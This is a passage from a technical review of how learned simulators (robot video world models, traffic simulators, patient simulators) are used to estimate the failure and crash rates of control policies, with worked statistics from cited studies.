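A simpler safeguard is to draw some of the rollouts from the unaltered model. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, sample from the mixture $\alpha g+(1-\alpha)\hat p$, so no weight can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha=0.5$, the largest possible weight for the cart is 2 instead of billions. Bounded weights also allow a guarantee for a finite number of rollouts. With probability at least $1-\beta$,

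$$q\le\hat q+\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\beta)}{n}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(n-1)(1-\alpha)},$$

where $V$ is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes. The guarantee is expensive when no failures turn up. To show with 95% confidence that the cart's violation probability is below 0.02% per approach, the engineer would need about 86,000 rollouts without a violation. Plain sampling would need 15,000.

Dietrich and colleagues use a learned model only to decide where to sample, and a separate simulator determines which samples fail. If the learned model is wrong, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased. In a warehouse whose only simulator is the learned model, errors in the model can also bias the estimate.

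### Searching inside a learned model

*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches for failures in a learned dynamics model, then checks them in the original simulator. It was tested on a parking car, a humanoid robot that must stay upright and a car on a winding road. The world model learns from the step-by-step log of the agent's training. Given a starting configuration, such as a road layout, it simulates several episodes, including the agent's actions. Each configuration's score combines the predicted probability that the episode ends at each step with the predicted probability that such an ending is a failure.

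In each run, the researchers tested the 50 most suspicious configurations in the original simulator. The best search method for each task found an average of 14.5 new failures in parking, 21.5 for the humanoid and 12.2 on the road. The best alternatives, which predict failure directly from the configuration, found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8. Random testing found fewer than one in each driving task and at most four for the humanoid. So the world model was useful for finding failures, even though most of its proposals either passed or repeated a failure already in the log.

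But its scores are not probabilities. Training used extra copies of the failures, which inflates the predicted risks. On the road, the simulated car sometimes continued past the point of the real crash, which pushed the scores toward zero. Both errors can leave the ranking of the configurations unchanged, and Xu and colleagues use only the ranking. Their log also contained the tested agent's own failures, in 2.6% to 11.5% of episodes, whereas the warehouse has no record of its controller.

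### Real failures and defects of the model

A search for failures tends to find states where the model exaggerates the danger, just as training tends to lead the policy toward states where the model understates it. Suppose the cart's model wrongly predicts a violation for one combination of load and brake wear, which occurs on one approach in 10,000 (0.01%). The model's other violations have a probability of 0.0032%, so about three quarters of the simulated violations would be false, and an efficient search would mostly find those.

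A search can also exploit the definition of failure. O'Kelly and colleagues measured time to collision from the center of the car, which gave sideswipes lower values than front or rear collisions, and their most dangerous rollouts included many sideswipes. Even when the physics is accurate, a search can make other drivers behave bizarrely. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) used a conventional traffic simulator and reports collisions in 85% of search episodes, but none when the vehicle controlled by the search followed its default driving rules instead. Adding criteria for feasible and natural driving shifted the collisions toward hard braking, a more realistic cause than a driver accelerating into other cars.

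The best check on a failure is to reproduce it outside the model. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, find failures in a simulator that needs little compute and then adapt them to a more detailed one, where the same disturbances may no longer cause a crash. The warehouse could load the real cart as in the simulated violation, fit equally worn brakes, and run it on an open floor with a painted line instead of a dock edge. One safe stop wouldn't rule out the failure, because if those conditions cause a violation one time in five, a single replay will miss it 80% of the time.

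If a replay is impossible, the engineer can look for the step at which the rollout first departs from the logged data. A violation that follows from transitions like those in the log is more credible than one that begins with an implausible change, such as brakes becoming less worn, or with a state unlike any in the log. But a failure that starts in an unfamiliar state may still be real, because real accidents also tend to start in states the operator avoided.

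### When the search finds nothing

Researchers can at least check a false failure, but no search, however long, will find a real accident that the model predicts to be safe. Lee and colleagues point out that falsification generally can't prove the absence of failures even in the simulator it searches.

Learned models can miss many failures. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave a robot world model 484 action sequences that fail in the reference simulator. After fine-tuning on the standard data, the model predicted success for 80% of them. *WorldFailBench* (2026) found that a model can also get the overall success rate roughly right but be wrong about the conditions in which a policy starts to fail.

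Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that a new controller has a serious flaw, and there is an 80% chance that the model would not reproduce such a flaw. If a perfect search of the model finds nothing, the engineer should lower the 50% estimate only to 44%.

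## Do learned video models predict when a robot will fail?

A robot that packs bags or clears tables works from camera images, and no short list of numbers describes everything it might touch. Researchers therefore often simulate such robots with action-conditioned video models. Given the current images and a sequence of robot movements, these models generate the images that should follow.

### Rollouts made of video

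Rollouts work as they did for the cart, except that generated camera images replace the state. The model starts from real images of the scene, and the policy chooses the robot's movements for a short period at a time, such as one second. When the episode ends, a person or a vision-language model (one that answers questions about images) judges from the video whether the robot completed its task.

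Such a rollout is a closed loop, because the policy reacts to the generated images. Some studies use replay instead. They run the policy on a real robot or in a conventional simulator, record its actions, and give the whole sequence to the video model. Replay is an easier test because a badly generated image can't affect the policy's actions, and the recorded actions contain clues to the outcome. For example, if the gripper closed, opened and returned to the same spot, the first grasp probably failed. Replay also requires someone to run the policy first, so it can't estimate the safety cost of an untried policy.

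The judge replaces the cost rule and adds its own errors. In *WorldFailBench*, two AI models judged the outcomes and agreed on 90% of the videos. An expert settled the disagreements, and a human check of a sample of the agreed verdicts confirmed 97%. A 3% error rate matters little when comparing a policy that succeeds 40% of the time with one that succeeds 70%, but it is three times the warehouse's budget.

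### Good rankings on real robots

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested closed-loop evaluation against more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The team adapted the video generator Veo 2 to a two-armed robot with four cameras, then compared eight versions of a policy on five tasks, such as putting a snack into the pocket of a lunch bag. Each version faced 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both in the model and on the real robot, and people judged the 8-second videos. The model ranked the versions accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones. But the predicted rates were too low, so an engineer relying on them would have overestimated how often the robot fails.

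The researchers also edited the starting images with an image generator and rebuilt the edited scenes in the laboratory. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that extra toys on the table would matter least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates across these changes was 0.86. The videos also helped explain the failures. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy reached for a banana, a more familiar object.

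Quevedo and colleagues likewise found that the video model in their WorldGym system preserved the ranking of policies, but it underestimated the value of familiar actions and overestimated that of unfamiliar ones. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and real performance for a model trained on recordings of a robot playing with objects.

The highest correlation between predicted and real success rates, 0.98, comes from a replay study, *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The study used six policies that had each controlled a real robot in the same 90 sessions. Its video model received the first images and the recorded actions, and the language model GPT-5 judged the generated videos. Any policies that the video model ranked in the wrong order had almost the same real success rate. With only six policies,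 the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly 0.85 to just under 1.

### Videos of success after actions that fail

All of these studies tested the actions that policies actually chose. A different kind of test starts from a successful recording and changes the actions so that the robot should fail. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, use six such changes, including a weak grip, an early release and a tilted wrist. They define optimism bias as the share of failing action sequences for which the model generates a success:

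$$\text{optimism bias}=P(\text{video shows success}\mid\text{the real attempt fails}).$$

All 12 tested versions of robot and general-purpose video models showed optimism bias. Larger models didn't reliably follow the actions better, and a realistic-looking video was a poor sign that the model had followed the actions at all.

The size of the bias is harder to establish, because MiraBench assumes that its altered actions would fail. Xu and colleagues, in *World Models Dream of Success*, used the same kinds of changes but executed every altered sequence in a simulator. In their main test set, 484 sequences failed and 1,196 still succeeded. Xu and colleagues deliberately included mild changes, so the share of altered actions that would succeed may be much smaller in MiraBench. But whenever an altered action would have succeeded, MiraBench counts a correct prediction of success as optimism.

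The model that Xu and colleagues tested outputs a score for expected success along with its images, and a score above 0.5 counts as a prediction of success. It predicted success for 80% of the failures, as mentioned in the previous section, but for only 69% of the real successes, so the 80% figure is not evidence of a general bias toward predicting success. Its ROC-AUC was 0.495, no better than guessing.

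They then fine-tuned the original model on executed failures and successes as well. In the main comparison, this reduced the share of failures scored as successes to 30% and raised the ROC-AUC to 0.74. Across four training runs, that share ranged from 30% to 43%. However, the share of successes scored as failures rose from 31% to 38%. The improvement may also be smaller in new situations, because only 53 of the 484 test failures came from demonstrations absent from the standard training data.

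A low optimism bias can be just as misleading. On a suite of longer tasks, the model predicted success for only 2.5% of failures, both before and after the extra training. But it also predicted failure for 99% of the successes, so its optimism bias was low only because it predicted failure almost every time.

In a small test with a real robot arm picking up and putting down a cup, people, rather than the model itself, judged the predicted videos. Three judges watched predictions for 15 failing action sequences without knowing which model had made each video. By majority vote, they saw success in 8 videos from the model adapted only to successful recordings and in none after training on failures. An automatic measure based on image similarity counted 13 and 6 successes for the same two models. The improvement was similar by both measures, but the number of failures predicted as successes depended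 heavily on which measure was used.

### Why the training data matters

Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so a video model trains on many examples of objects rising with a closing gripper and few of objects slipping out of it. This is the problem of thin logs again, but here the missing data is about failed contact. Yin and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the training data. A vision-language model proposed tasks, and a robot attempted them for up to eight hours without supervision, often failing in varied ways. The researchers then compared a video model trained on six hours of this play with one trained on six hours of human demonstrations.

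The play data reduced the difference between generated and real videos by only about 2% for successful grasps, but by 13–18% for missed grasps, slips, slides and collisions. Since the amount of data was the same, this is good evidence that coverage of failures matters. However, the measure compares images, and a generated video can look close to the real one but still show the wrong outcome.

The kind of failure in the training data also seems to matter. Xu and colleagues compared 140 failures from policies with 140 failures made by altering successful demonstrations. Training on the policies' failures left optimism bias at 67%, while training on the altered demonstrations reduced it to 47%. An altered demonstration matches a successful one up to the moment of the change, which may help a model learn which action caused the failure. The two sets also differed in the types and timing of the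 failures, which may explain part of the result.

Tu and colleagues trained a video model on altered actions without executing them. The model generates several videos for the same actions, and training rewards those that follow the actions and look physically plausible. To measure how well a model follows actions, they had a separate network infer the actions from each generated video and compared them with the actions the model was given. The best competing model had an error of 0.45 on successful runs and 0.71 on failed ones, while their model's error was about 0.33 on both. Most of this improvement came from earlier training on robot data and videos of human hands. Training on altered actions reduced the average error only from 0.355 to 0.332.

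A predicted video can be physically plausible and still show the wrong outcome. For example, a cup slipping from the gripper and a cup staying in it can both look plausible, but only one matches reality. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li et al., 2026) trained a network on human reports of visible defects, such as an object that rises after a missed grasp, and used it to improve a video model. This reduced the share of test videos with implausible interactions from 48% to 6%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method can still reward plausible but wrong videos when the camera's view is limited or blocked.

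### The right total from the wrong episodes

In a separate test, Li and colleagues replayed 240 action sequences from four policies in DreamTrue and in an older model, Ctrl-World. The actions came from a conventional simulator, in which 96 attempts had succeeded and 144 had failed. People judged the generated videos:

| Model | Failures shown as successes | Successes shown as failures | Error in overall success rate |
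|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 26 of 144 | 13 of 96 | 5.4 points too high |
| DreamTrue | 12 of 144 | 11 of 96 | 0.4 points too high |

DreamTrue was better on every measure, but its estimate of the overall success rate was nearly exact because its errors cancelled out. It got 23 episodes wrong, 12 in one direction and 11 in the other. For groups of ten episodes with the same policy, task and visual setting, its estimated success rate was off by an average of 7 percentage points.

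An estimate can therefore get the total right while predicting the wrong failures. *GigaWorld-1* (GigaWorld Team, 2026) introduces a benchmark that also checks whether a video model gets the outcomes of subtasks right. *WorldFailBench* compares failures in more detail, by type, the stage at which they occur, and the conditions that cause them. Its main experiments ran five policies in closed loop in seven video models, on 20 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, with 50 episodes per policy and task.

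DW05's success rates matched the simulator's best, with a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.26 for the next best model. Repeated simulator runs had a correlation of 0.94 with the original runs, so chance explains little of the shortfall. DW05's correlation fell to 0.46 for planning failures, such as choosing the wrong object, and to 0.35 for execution failures, such as dropping the correct object. It was only 0.05 for the stage of the task at which policies failed.

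One of the tasks was to arrange blocks by size. In the simulator, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of episodes and while placing a block in 16%. In videos generated by a model called DreamDojo, the rates were 6% for grasping and 46% for placing. An engineer who trusted the videos would have worked on placing blocks, even though most failures in the simulator happened during grasping.

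The researchers also chose 60 pairs of similar scenes in which a policy's success rate in the simulator differed sharply from one scene to the other. In 95% of the comparisons, the video models underestimated the change. For example, turning a bottle another 20 degrees reduced one policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted an increase, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 points. So a small change to a scene can make a reliable policy dangerous without changing its estimated safety cost much.

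### How both sets of results can be true

Google DeepMind's model predicted too many failures, whereas the tests with altered actions found too many successes. These results don't contradict each other. Let $q$ be a policy's true failure rate, $m$ the share of its failures that a model shows as successes, and $f$ the share of its successes that the model shows as failures. The estimated failure rate is

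$$\hat q=(1-m)\,q+f\,(1-q).$$

The estimate is too low only if $mq$ is larger than $f(1-q)$. If half of a policy's attempts fail, this happens whenever $m$ is larger than $f$. If 1% fail, $m$ has to be more than 99 times $f$. A model can therefore miss most failures and still overestimate a good policy's failure rate, because it wrongly predicts failure for some of the policy's many successes.

The table applies the formula to the measured error shares, assuming that they would stay the same for a new policy:

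| Model | $m$ | $f$ | Estimate if 1% of attempts fail | Estimate if 60% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 18% | 14% | 14% | 55% |
| DreamTrue | 8% | 11% | 12% | 60% |
| Xu and colleagues, standard data | 80% | 31% | 31% | 25% |
| Xu and colleagues, with executed failures | 30% | 38% | 38% | 57% |

The upper two rows come from different tasks than the lower two, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. But none of these models could be used to confirm that a policy meets a 1% budget. DreamTrue would rank a policy with a 1% failure rate well ahead of one with 60%, but would still estimate the better policy's failure rate at 12%. The model trained on standard data would rank them in the wrong order.

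A model is most dangerous when $f$ is close to zero and $m$ is close to one, because its estimated failure rate would then be near zero for every policy. This could happen if the model reproduced successes well but its training data contained almost no failures. Improving the generated videos of success without improving those of failure could therefore turn an overestimate of the failure rate into an underestimate.

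The studies differ in other ways that affect their correlations. The Google DeepMind team and Tu and colleagues averaged each policy's results over 80 or 90 varied scenes or sessions, which lets errors cancel. *WorldFailBench* calculated a correlation within each task and averaged the correlations. Three of its five policies were also versions of the same policy trained on different amounts of data, and these versions may have been harder to tell apart. Replay probably helped Tu and colleagues, but a good ranking does not require it, because the Google DeepMind model ranked policies well in a closed loop.

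### Failed tasks and physical harm

The figures so far count unfinished tasks. A missed grasp usually harms nobody, but a robot can injure someone while completing its task. A judge asked only about success would miss that injury, so for a safety estimate the judge needs to be asked separately about harm.

Choromanski and colleagues looked for harm directly by generating scenes that contained a hazard and pairing them with ambiguous instructions. They used a language model to discard any scene in which the image or the instruction alone was enough to tell what was safe, then ran their best policy on the remaining scenes in the video model. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it shut a laptop with a pair of scissors inside when told to close the laptop. When the researchers rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot behaved the same way.

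The search revealed dangerous behavior before anyone was at risk but, like adaptive stress testing, it produced failure scenarios rather than a probability of harm. Both examples may also be relatively easy to predict, since the danger is visible in the path the policy chose. The gripper's force on a hand is harder to predict because images don't record force. The researchers list contact with small objects as a weakness of the model, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

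Training data on harm is also harder to collect than data on failed tasks. Yin and colleagues kept their robot within conservative limits during play, so it could drop objects but had little opportunity to do serious damage. Xu and colleagues' method requires someone to execute the failing actions, which is reasonable with a cup but not with a person's hand. An instrumented dummy hand could supply some of the missing data, including contact force.

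## Can learned traffic simulators measure a driving policy's collision risk?

Whether a car crashes depends partly on how other people respond to it. If an automated car stops abruptly, the driver behind may brake in time, swerve or hit it. A traffic simulator therefore needs a model of other road users as well as of the car. Write $s_t$ for the positions and speeds of everyone in the scene, $a_t$ for the automated car's action, and $u_t$ for everyone else's actions. Then

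$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t,u_t),\qquad u_t\sim p(u\mid s_t).$$

Engineers know the physics of moving vehicles, $f$, fairly well. They mainly need logged data to learn how people behave in a given situation, $p(u\mid s)$. The candidate policy is the driving software, and researchers usually express its safety cost as crashes per mile.

### Replayed, rule-based and learned drivers

The simplest simulators replay recorded traffic, so every other car follows its logged path whatever the automated car does. *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2021) points out that replayed cars can't interact with the car under test. Their paths reflect how people responded to the behavior policy, not the candidate policy. Suppose the automated car drives 5 m/s slower than the logged car did, and a replayed car follows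 20 m behind at the logged speed. After four seconds the replayed car runs into it, a crash that almost any real driver would avoid. Replay can also hide a crash. If a driver in the log braked to let the original car merge, the replayed car brakes the same way however abruptly the automated car merges.

Rule-based drivers do react to other cars. In the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a common car-following rule, a driver's acceleration depends on their own speed, the gap to the car ahead and the difference in speed between the two cars. Transport engineers designed such rules to study traffic flow and to avoid accidents. A simulated driver who always pays attention will compensate for many of the automated car's mistakes, so the collision count tends to be too low.

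Learned drivers are networks trained to imitate recorded trajectories, such as the highway drivers of O'Kelly and colleagues. The recordings show almost only normal driving, so small errors can build up until the simulated cars leave the road or hit each other. Errors also spread from car to car, because one car's odd behavior affects the cars around it. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, note that crash rates in such simulators can be far higher than in real traffic. But a learned model can also produce too few crashes. For example, if it too rarely simulates short distances between a car in a roundabout and one about to enter, it will underestimate how often they collide.

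### No accidents or 276

In the 2021 study, Yan and colleagues compared rule-based traffic with traffic fitted to data. They simulated a three-lane highway using about 8,200 hours of recorded driving. In each situation, such as following a car at a certain speed and distance, the simulated drivers chose each action about as often as the recorded drivers did. Small errors in these frequencies accumulated until the simulated speeds no longer matched the real ones, so the researchers adjusted the frequencies as little as possible while requiring the long-run distribution of speeds to match the data. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap, this reduced the mismatch in speed from 0.79 to 0.15. SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, scored 0.76 with rule-based IDM drivers.

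They then tested the same simple rule-based driving policy in five million runs of 400 m in each simulator. SUMO produced no accidents, so by its results the policy would meet any cost budget. The data-fitted traffic produced 276 accidents, or 5.5 per 100,000 runs. Chance can't explain the difference, since five million runs without an accident make a rate above 0.06 per 100,000 very unlikely in SUMO.

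However, the comparison doesn't show that 5.5 is correct. That figure amounts to about one accident per 4,500 miles, whereas the average human driver crashes about once per 330,000 miles, according to the Michigan assessment described below. The tested policy may be that bad, or the simulated traffic may be too dangerous. Yan and colleagues checked speeds, gaps and lane changes against real data, but they had no record of this policy in real traffic. Their simulated drivers also switch to rule-based models in situations the recordings don't cover, which probably include many of the moments just before a crash.

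### How NeuralNDE corrects its drivers

NeuralNDE, the simulator from the 2023 study, combines learned drivers with explicit control over how often they crash. It simulates a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where roadside sensors recorded the vehicles' movements, including some real crashes. Every 0.4 seconds of simulated time, it does the following:

1. The behavior model, a neural network, takes the last two seconds of every vehicle's movement and predicts a probability distribution over their next positions. The simulator draws one set of positions from it.
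2. The conflict critic checks whether any vehicles would overlap. If none would, the positions stand. If some would, the critic allows the crash with a probability that depends on its type, such as rear-end or sideswipe.
3. If the critic rejects the crash, the safety mapping network changes the vehicles' movements to prevent it. The researchers trained this network to imitate a physical rule in which two vehicles about to collide repel each other along their directions of travel.

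Yan and colleagues trained the behavior model on the recorded trajectories, with the same kind of adversarial training that O'Kelly and colleagues used for their drivers. This training alone didn't produce a realistic crash rate. They report that adding the safety mapping network reduces the error in the crash rate by several orders of magnitude, so without it the simulated drivers must have crashed far too often.

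To calibrate the conflict critic, they began with the same acceptance probability $p$ for every crash type. After each batch of simulations, they updated it according to

$$p_{\text{new}}=p_{\text{old}}\,\frac{\text{real crash rate}}{\text{simulated crash rate}}.$$

Once the overall simulated crash rate matched the real one, they multiplied the acceptance probability for each crash type by that type's share of real crashes, divided by its share of simulated ones. For example, if the critic accepts 10% of predicted crashes and the simulated crash rate is 20 times too high, the acceptance probability for the next batch is 10% / 20 = 0.5%. If the overall rate then matches, but rear-end crashes make up 60% of simulated crashes and 30% of real ones, their acceptance probability is halved to 0.25%.

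In about 15,000 simulated hours, NeuralNDE had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout. The mix of crash types also matched police reports from 2016 to 2020. But the researchers had tuned the critic to match both the crash rate and the mix of crash types, so these results show that the tuning worked, not that the model could predict the crash rate of a roundabout without crash statistics to tune to.

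Crash severity and near-misses are better tests, because the tuning didn't target them. NeuralNDE reproduced both well. For near-misses, the researchers compared the distances between vehicles and the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it. Those data came from the roundabout where the model was trained, so the result is weak evidence for how well it would do elsewhere. The researchers also tested the model on a German roundabout, but only for normal driving.

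### Making dangerous traffic more common

Crashes are too rare in realistic traffic for plain sampling, so a naturalistic and adversarial driving environment makes dangerous behavior more frequent and corrects the crash count by importance sampling. The method that Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* selects this behavior by multiplying, for each nearby vehicle, the natural probability of every possible maneuver by the estimated probability that the maneuver would cause a crash. It then makes the dangerous maneuvers of the most threatening vehicle up to 3,000 times as likely, while all the others drive naturally.

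Suppose a driver at a junction has a natural probability of 1 in 100,000 of running a red light in front of the automated car. The method raises this to 3%, so a resulting crash counts as 1/3,000 of a crash. At a roundabout, where the method caps such probabilities at 1%, it would make the same event 1,000 times as likely, so the crash would count as 1/1,000.

As with the cart, the weights can't correct errors in the natural probabilities. The search can also miss failures because it uses a model of human driving, rather than the software under test, to estimate which maneuvers are dangerous. If the software fails in a situation that a person would handle, the method may not make that situation more frequent, and the test may never reach it.

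*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan et al., 2025) applied this approach to Autoware, an open-source driving system. TeraSim extends SUMO with "adversities", each of which has a trigger, a dangerous behavior and a probability. For example, when a driver comes within 20 m of a car that is at least 5 m/s slower, a rear-end conflict has a small chance of beginning. Real crash statistics determine how often such events occur.

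In about 6,000 test episodes, Autoware's planner crashed 0.00416 times per mile, or once every 240 miles. That is more than 2,000 times the rate Sun and colleagues give for the average human driver, 0.00000186 crashes per mile. The planner was given the true positions of surrounding objects and the true state of the traffic lights, so the test excluded crashes caused by failing to see a pedestrian or misreading a light. The complete system could well have a higher crash rate.

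One of these crashes shows how much the result depends on the simulated drivers. A driver cut in sharply, and the automated car braked to a stop. It then accelerated so slowly that the car behind hit it. The researchers reasonably blame this partly on Autoware's caution, but the crash also required the following driver to fail to react. Estimating how often real drivers would fail to react in that situation requires data on human driving.

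### The same software, half as bad

In their 2025 assessment, Liu and colleagues used TeraSim to test Autoware in a simulated version of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track for automated vehicles. They again supplied the true positions of other road users. The two results look quite different when expressed as multiples of the human rate:

| | TeraSim study | Michigan assessment |
|---|---|---|
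| Test episodes | about 6,000 | about 3,500 |
| Autoware's crashes per million miles | 4,160 | 3,010 |
| Human crashes per million miles | 1.86 | 3.00 |
| Autoware's rate relative to humans | about 2,200 times | about 1,000 times |

Autoware's rate fell by only 28%. Most of the change in the ratio comes from using a different human figure, which is 61% higher. Estimates of how much safer or more dangerous a car is than a human driver therefore depend heavily on which human crashes the comparison includes.

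Either result would be enough to reject Autoware if the cost budget were the human crash rate, because even a tenfold error in the simulator wouldn't change the decision. A safer car is much harder to judge. If unrealistic behavior by the simulated drivers added ten false crashes per million miles, it would hardly affect an estimate of 3,010, but it would make a car with the human rate of 3 look more than four times as dangerous as a human driver.

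The assessment also excluded episodes in which Autoware got stuck on the route. This sometimes happened after it replanned its path in a small roundabout, a fault that its developers later fixed. Excluding such episodes makes sense if the simulation itself has failed, but a car stopped in a roundabout can cause a crash, so excluding them could make the estimate too low.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same crash rate of 0.00301 per mile, so it isn't independent confirmation. It also reports a separate test of 14 driving skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in. Autoware passed six in both the 2025 and 2026 reports, but not the same six, and the set of test cases had changed. In 2025 it failed 14 of 46 cut-in cases and passed all 53 cases of turning left across traffic. In 2026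 it passed all 36 cut-in cases but had collisions in 2.6% of 91 left-turn cases.

The researchers also drove an Autoware-equipped car on the real track, with virtual traffic that the car's software treated as real. They saw a variety of crashes, as in the simulation. This is useful evidence that the simulated car moves realistically, but not that the simulated drivers behave realistically, because the virtual traffic came from the same traffic model.

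### What crash statistics leave open

The drivers in the Michigan assessment are mostly rule-based. They follow IDM, with settings fitted to recorded driving, and a standard SUMO rule for changing lanes. To add human error, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, give each driver a certain probability of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They tune the probabilities of different errors over repeated simulations, at most doubling or halving each one per round, until the simulated crash types match real statistics.

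The simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's crash data. As with NeuralNDE, the simulator was tuned to match the real-world figure. If that figure leaves out unreported minor collisions, a simulator that counts every contact as a crash will also have drivers who are too careful.

More importantly, matching the crash rate of human traffic doesn't fix how people respond to an automated car. The crash rate $R$ is a sum over types of conflict,

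$$R=\sum_j c_j\,q_j,$$

where $c_j$ is how often conflict $j$ occurs and $q_j$ is the probability that the people involved fail to prevent a crash. Calibration makes this sum correct for human traffic. An automated car can change both factors, but the simulation only has the $q_j$ learned from encounters between people.

Suppose human drivers cause one hard-braking conflict per 1,000 miles, and the driver behind fails to stop in one of every 1,000 conflicts. That gives one crash per million miles. If an automated car brakes hard three times as often, the simulator estimates three crashes per million miles. But the car may also brake for no visible reason, and drivers behind it may then fail to stop twice as often, making the true rate six crashes per million miles. People might instead keep a greater distance from a car they recognize as automated, which would make the estimate too high.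 Yan and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that people may drive differently around automated vehicles and that NeuralNDE might need further work to account for this.

Simulators with the same human crash rate can therefore predict different crash rates for the same automated car. For example, drivers in one simulator might often ignore a neighboring car for one second, while drivers in another do so less often but for three seconds. With suitable probabilities for these lapses, both simulators would match Michigan's crash rate. If an automated car always gives the driver behind it two seconds to react, a one-second lapse would never cause that driver to hit it, but a three-second lapse could. Researchers can't tell from crash statistics alone which simulator is right.

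The kinds of error matter too. Liu and colleagues cite research that attributes 41% of crashes to recognition errors, 33% to bad decisions, 11% to poor execution and 7% to sleepiness. The mechanism they describe, ignoring a nearby vehicle, corresponds most closely to recognition errors. It doesn't seem to directly cover a driver who sees the automated car but misjudges what it will do, although unfamiliar behavior could obviously cause a crash that way.

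NeuralNDE's safety mapping network could cause a similar problem. If an automated car made an unusual move and a collision was imminent, the network would usually correct the simulated human driver's movement in time, and the critic would allow a crash only as often as in conflicts between human drivers. Real drivers may avoid fewer crashes in a situation they have never seen. Logs from roads where automated cars already drive would be the natural source of data on how well people react, though they would contain responses to the current software rather than the new version.

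### Realistic crashes and company simulators

A simulated crash can be of the right type and still develop implausibly. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents *CrashSim*, a system that aims to reproduce what drivers do in the seconds before impact. It starts with a recorded scene of normal traffic, in which a vision-language model picks out an interaction that could become dangerous. *CrashSim* then retrieves a similar real crash from a small library and uses the relative motion and timing of that crash to steer a diffusion model of traffic.

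Drivers in CrashSim's simulated crashes usually brake before impact, as drivers in real crashes do. In two competing methods, which search mainly for collisions, the other driver tends to keep accelerating toward the automated car. This difference matters for a safety estimate because braking changes both the force of a crash and the chance of avoiding it. CrashSim also came closest to the real mix of crash types, but this is partly because national statistics on that mix guide the system.

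Peng and colleagues used CrashSim to create more than 4,000 crash and near-crash scenarios. Five driving policies differed more in safety when tested on these scenarios than on ordinary recorded traffic, so the collection is useful for comparing policies and finding weaknesses. However, as with other searches for failures, the share of scenarios in which a policy crashes is not a crash rate per mile. Converting one into the other would require knowing how often each scenario occurs on the road and how often the new policy would get into it.

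Other simulators generate video of the whole scene, which would also allow tests of the car's perception. In 2025, Sun and colleagues judged that such models looked realistic but often simulated road users' behavior and physics poorly, especially in longer simulations. Waymo, whose robotaxis served the public in ten US cities by early 2026, has a world model, and the claims about what it can do come from the company. Liu and colleagues note that driving companies have disclosed little about their internal safety tests.

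The most relevant validation would compare a software version's simulated crash rate with its crash rate on the road. At three crashes per million miles, measuring the road rate to within about 10% takes about 33 million miles, which is feasible only for a large fleet. A close match would be much stronger evidence than a match between simulated and real crash rates for human drivers, because it would reflect how people respond to the automated car. But the evidence would be about a version already on the road, and a new version that brakes or merges differently could provoke responses that appear in neither the simulator nor the fleet's data.

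## Can learned patient simulators show that a treatment policy is safe?

Unlike traffic recordings, which show most of the cars a driver reacts to, health records omit much of what a doctor reacts to, such as a patient who looks grey or has stopped answering questions. A simulator's estimate of a treatment's effect, if learned from these records, can therefore partly reflect the doctor's reasons for giving the treatment.

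Most of the examples here concern sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's faulty response to an infection. Doctors give fluids through a drip and, if blood pressure stays too low, add vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, more than 40% of patients with septic shock, the most severe form, die in hospital, and experts still disagree about the right balance of fluids and vasopressors. In these examples, a candidate policy is a rule that sets both doses every few hours, and its safety cost is the probability that the patient dies.

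### From health records to simulated patients

The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, built from 17,083 admissions to one American teaching hospital. They turned the records into a model in four steps:

1. Cut up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis into 4-hour steps.
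2. Describe the patient at each step by 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, and group similar descriptions into states.
3. Sort the doses of fluid and vasopressor into five levels each, which gives 25 possible treatments.
4. Count how often patients in each state who received each treatment moved to each other state, and whether they were alive after 90 days.

*Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulator that is a table of 750 × 750 × 25 transition probabilities. Later simulators mostly replace the table with a neural network, as *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2018) did early on. In a diabetes simulator, the treatment could be an insulin dose and the outcome dangerously low blood sugar.

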